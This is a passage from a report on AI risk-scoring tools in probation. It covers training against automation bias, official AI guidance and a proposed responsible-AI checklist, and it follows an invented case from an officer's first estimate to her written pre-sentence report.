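| Total mistakes | 9 | 14 |

The officers in this invented example catch twice as many wrong scores, but they make more mistakes overall because the course has taught them to distrust every score. A trainer who counted only the wrong scores caught would call the course a success. In a real caseload, wrong scores are presumably rarer than one in four, so the extra distrust would do even more harm.

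The closest evidence on training is the experiment in which military academy participants showed less automation bias than the public. It compared two existing groups and didn't randomly assign justice officials to training. The academy participants also had a more realistic view of AI, but that attitude wouldn't by itself show that they made better decisions.

A probation service could run such a trial cheaply, because it can rarely train everybody at once. It could randomly choose which offices train first, then give all the offices the same test cases before the second group starts. The difference between the groups would show how the course affects work on test cases. To learn how it affects work on real cases, the service would also have to compare the offices' reports and overrides.

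### What services provide and propose

Most official guidance so far calls for general AI training. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, must train all new staff in AI under its *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) describes an online course on AI fundamentals for police in England and Wales. The course covers general principles, productivity, crime prevention and criminals' use of AI. Such courses are a reasonable start, but an officer could pass one without learning how to interpret a reconviction score.

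Rule 9 of the Council of Europe's 2024 recommendation says that users should be able to understand the basics of the technology, its purpose and the ethical rules. The draft explanatory report adds that managers should know more than the basics because they take part in decisions. It cites Finland, where prisoners and people on probation can also take an online AI course. Such a course could help a defendant question his own score. Panellists at the webinar summarised by EuroPris, the European prison services' organisation, suggested starting with AI literacy and case studies and appointing someone to oversee AI projects.

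The Confederation of European Probation (CEP) published practice recommendations on technology in November 2024, with a checklist for organisations planning to introduce a new system, according to CEP's *Recap* (2025). At a meeting in April 2026, its experts presented a new version that covers AI. In a poll at the meeting, about half of the participants said they were already using AI in probation, for example in administration, translation and case management (CEP, 2026).

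For England and Wales, McClory-Tiarks and colleagues propose a Responsible AI Checklist written specifically for probation, in their July 2026 paper for HM Inspectorate of Probation. They would adapt one that police chiefs adopted in 2025, because probation decisions can affect a person's liberty and family life for years. They want the service to publish it and give it five functions:

- a compulsory test before the service adopts an AI system
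- a record that staff keep current for as long as the system is in use
- a professional safeguard for practitioners
- protection for the rights of people under supervision
- a way to learn from results, and to change or withdraw a harmful system.

The third function could matter most to an individual officer. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that practitioners may feel pressure to follow a system's output even when they think it is wrong, and may lack the technical knowledge to challenge it. A published checklist would let an officer ask whether the service had tested the tool, without having to explain what is wrong with it herself.

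So far the proposal consists of functions, and the service would still have to write the questions and decide which tools to cover. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues include "statistical prediction models" in their definition of AI, but describe the Offender Assessment System as not being AI. If the checklist followed the second description, it could cover a note-taking app in detail but omit the formulas that officers must use for every court report. The service should therefore include any tool that estimates a person's risk.

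A checklist can also become a formality. *LLM Evaluation*, a policy brief on language models by the research project PROBabLE Futures, calls the effectiveness of human oversight questionable. A useful checklist would therefore require results from a test with real officers, such as how many wrong scores they caught, as well as confirmation that a human makes the final decision.

### One case from first judgement to written report

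In the earlier calculation, an invented formula put a man's chance of reconviction within two years at 47.5%, above the 45% threshold for the high band. Suppose an officer is writing his pre-sentence report after a burglary, and her service has adopted all of these procedures.

The officer reads the prosecution papers and interviews the defendant while the software hides the score. He has several convictions, some of them with two friends whose flat he used to share. He now lives with his sister and works shifts at a warehouse. She enters a provisional estimate of 35% and gives his job and his move as reasons.

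She then rates the items. The automated interview summary lists him as "in regular work", but under the tool's manual, work is stable only if the person has worked at least 20 hours in most of the past 13 weeks. His payslips show 20 hours or more in five of them. She records no stable work, reads him all the answers and asks whether anything is wrong. He thinks the rule is harsh but agrees the hours are right.

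After she confirms the answers, the score appears with an error range of 43 to 52%. The screen shows that previous convictions added 0.9, his age 0.6 and the lack of stable work 0.4. She realises she had counted the warehouse job in his favour, while the formula treats such irregular work as a risk. The formula doesn't include his move, so she considers overriding the rating to medium, with an estimate of 40%.

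Her manager asks her to "look again" at the employment rating because the office has too many high-risk cases. If she changed the rating, the score would fall to 37.8% and she wouldn't need an override. He offers no new information about the man's work, so she leaves it unchanged and reports the request through the separate route.

The case goes to a second officer because the score is close to the boundary and the first officer has proposed an override. He reads the papers and the interview transcript before looking at her conclusion. He notices that one of the two friends found the man his warehouse job and works the same shifts. She phones the man, who confirms this. The move has separated him from his friends less than she thought, so she drops the override and settles on 45%, which is still in the high band.

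She has moved ten points towards a score that was 12.5 points above her first estimate, an influence of 0.8. The file shows that a fact about his workplace changed her mind, but on a manager's spreadsheet the change would look like heavy deference to the score.

Before proposing a sentence, she asks herself whether she would propose the same one if his score were 44%. She would, so the band isn't deciding the matter. She writes:

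> "A statistical formula estimates a 47.5% chance that Mr A will be reconvicted within two years. A little under half of past offenders with similar answers were reconvicted. The result is in the high band, which starts at 45%, but the error range of 43 to 52% extends below that band. The main factors are his previous convictions, his age and his irregular work. Mr A has checked the answers and accepts them. In my opinion, the estimate is about right. Mr A has moved away from two friends with whom he used to offend, which the formula does not count, but he still works with one of them. I propose a community order with supervision and help to find steadier work. I would propose the same sentence if his score were just below the high band."

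The judge can tell which statements come from the formula and which are the officer's opinion. If Mr A's lawyer thinks the friend at the warehouse is a good influence, she can call him as a witness.
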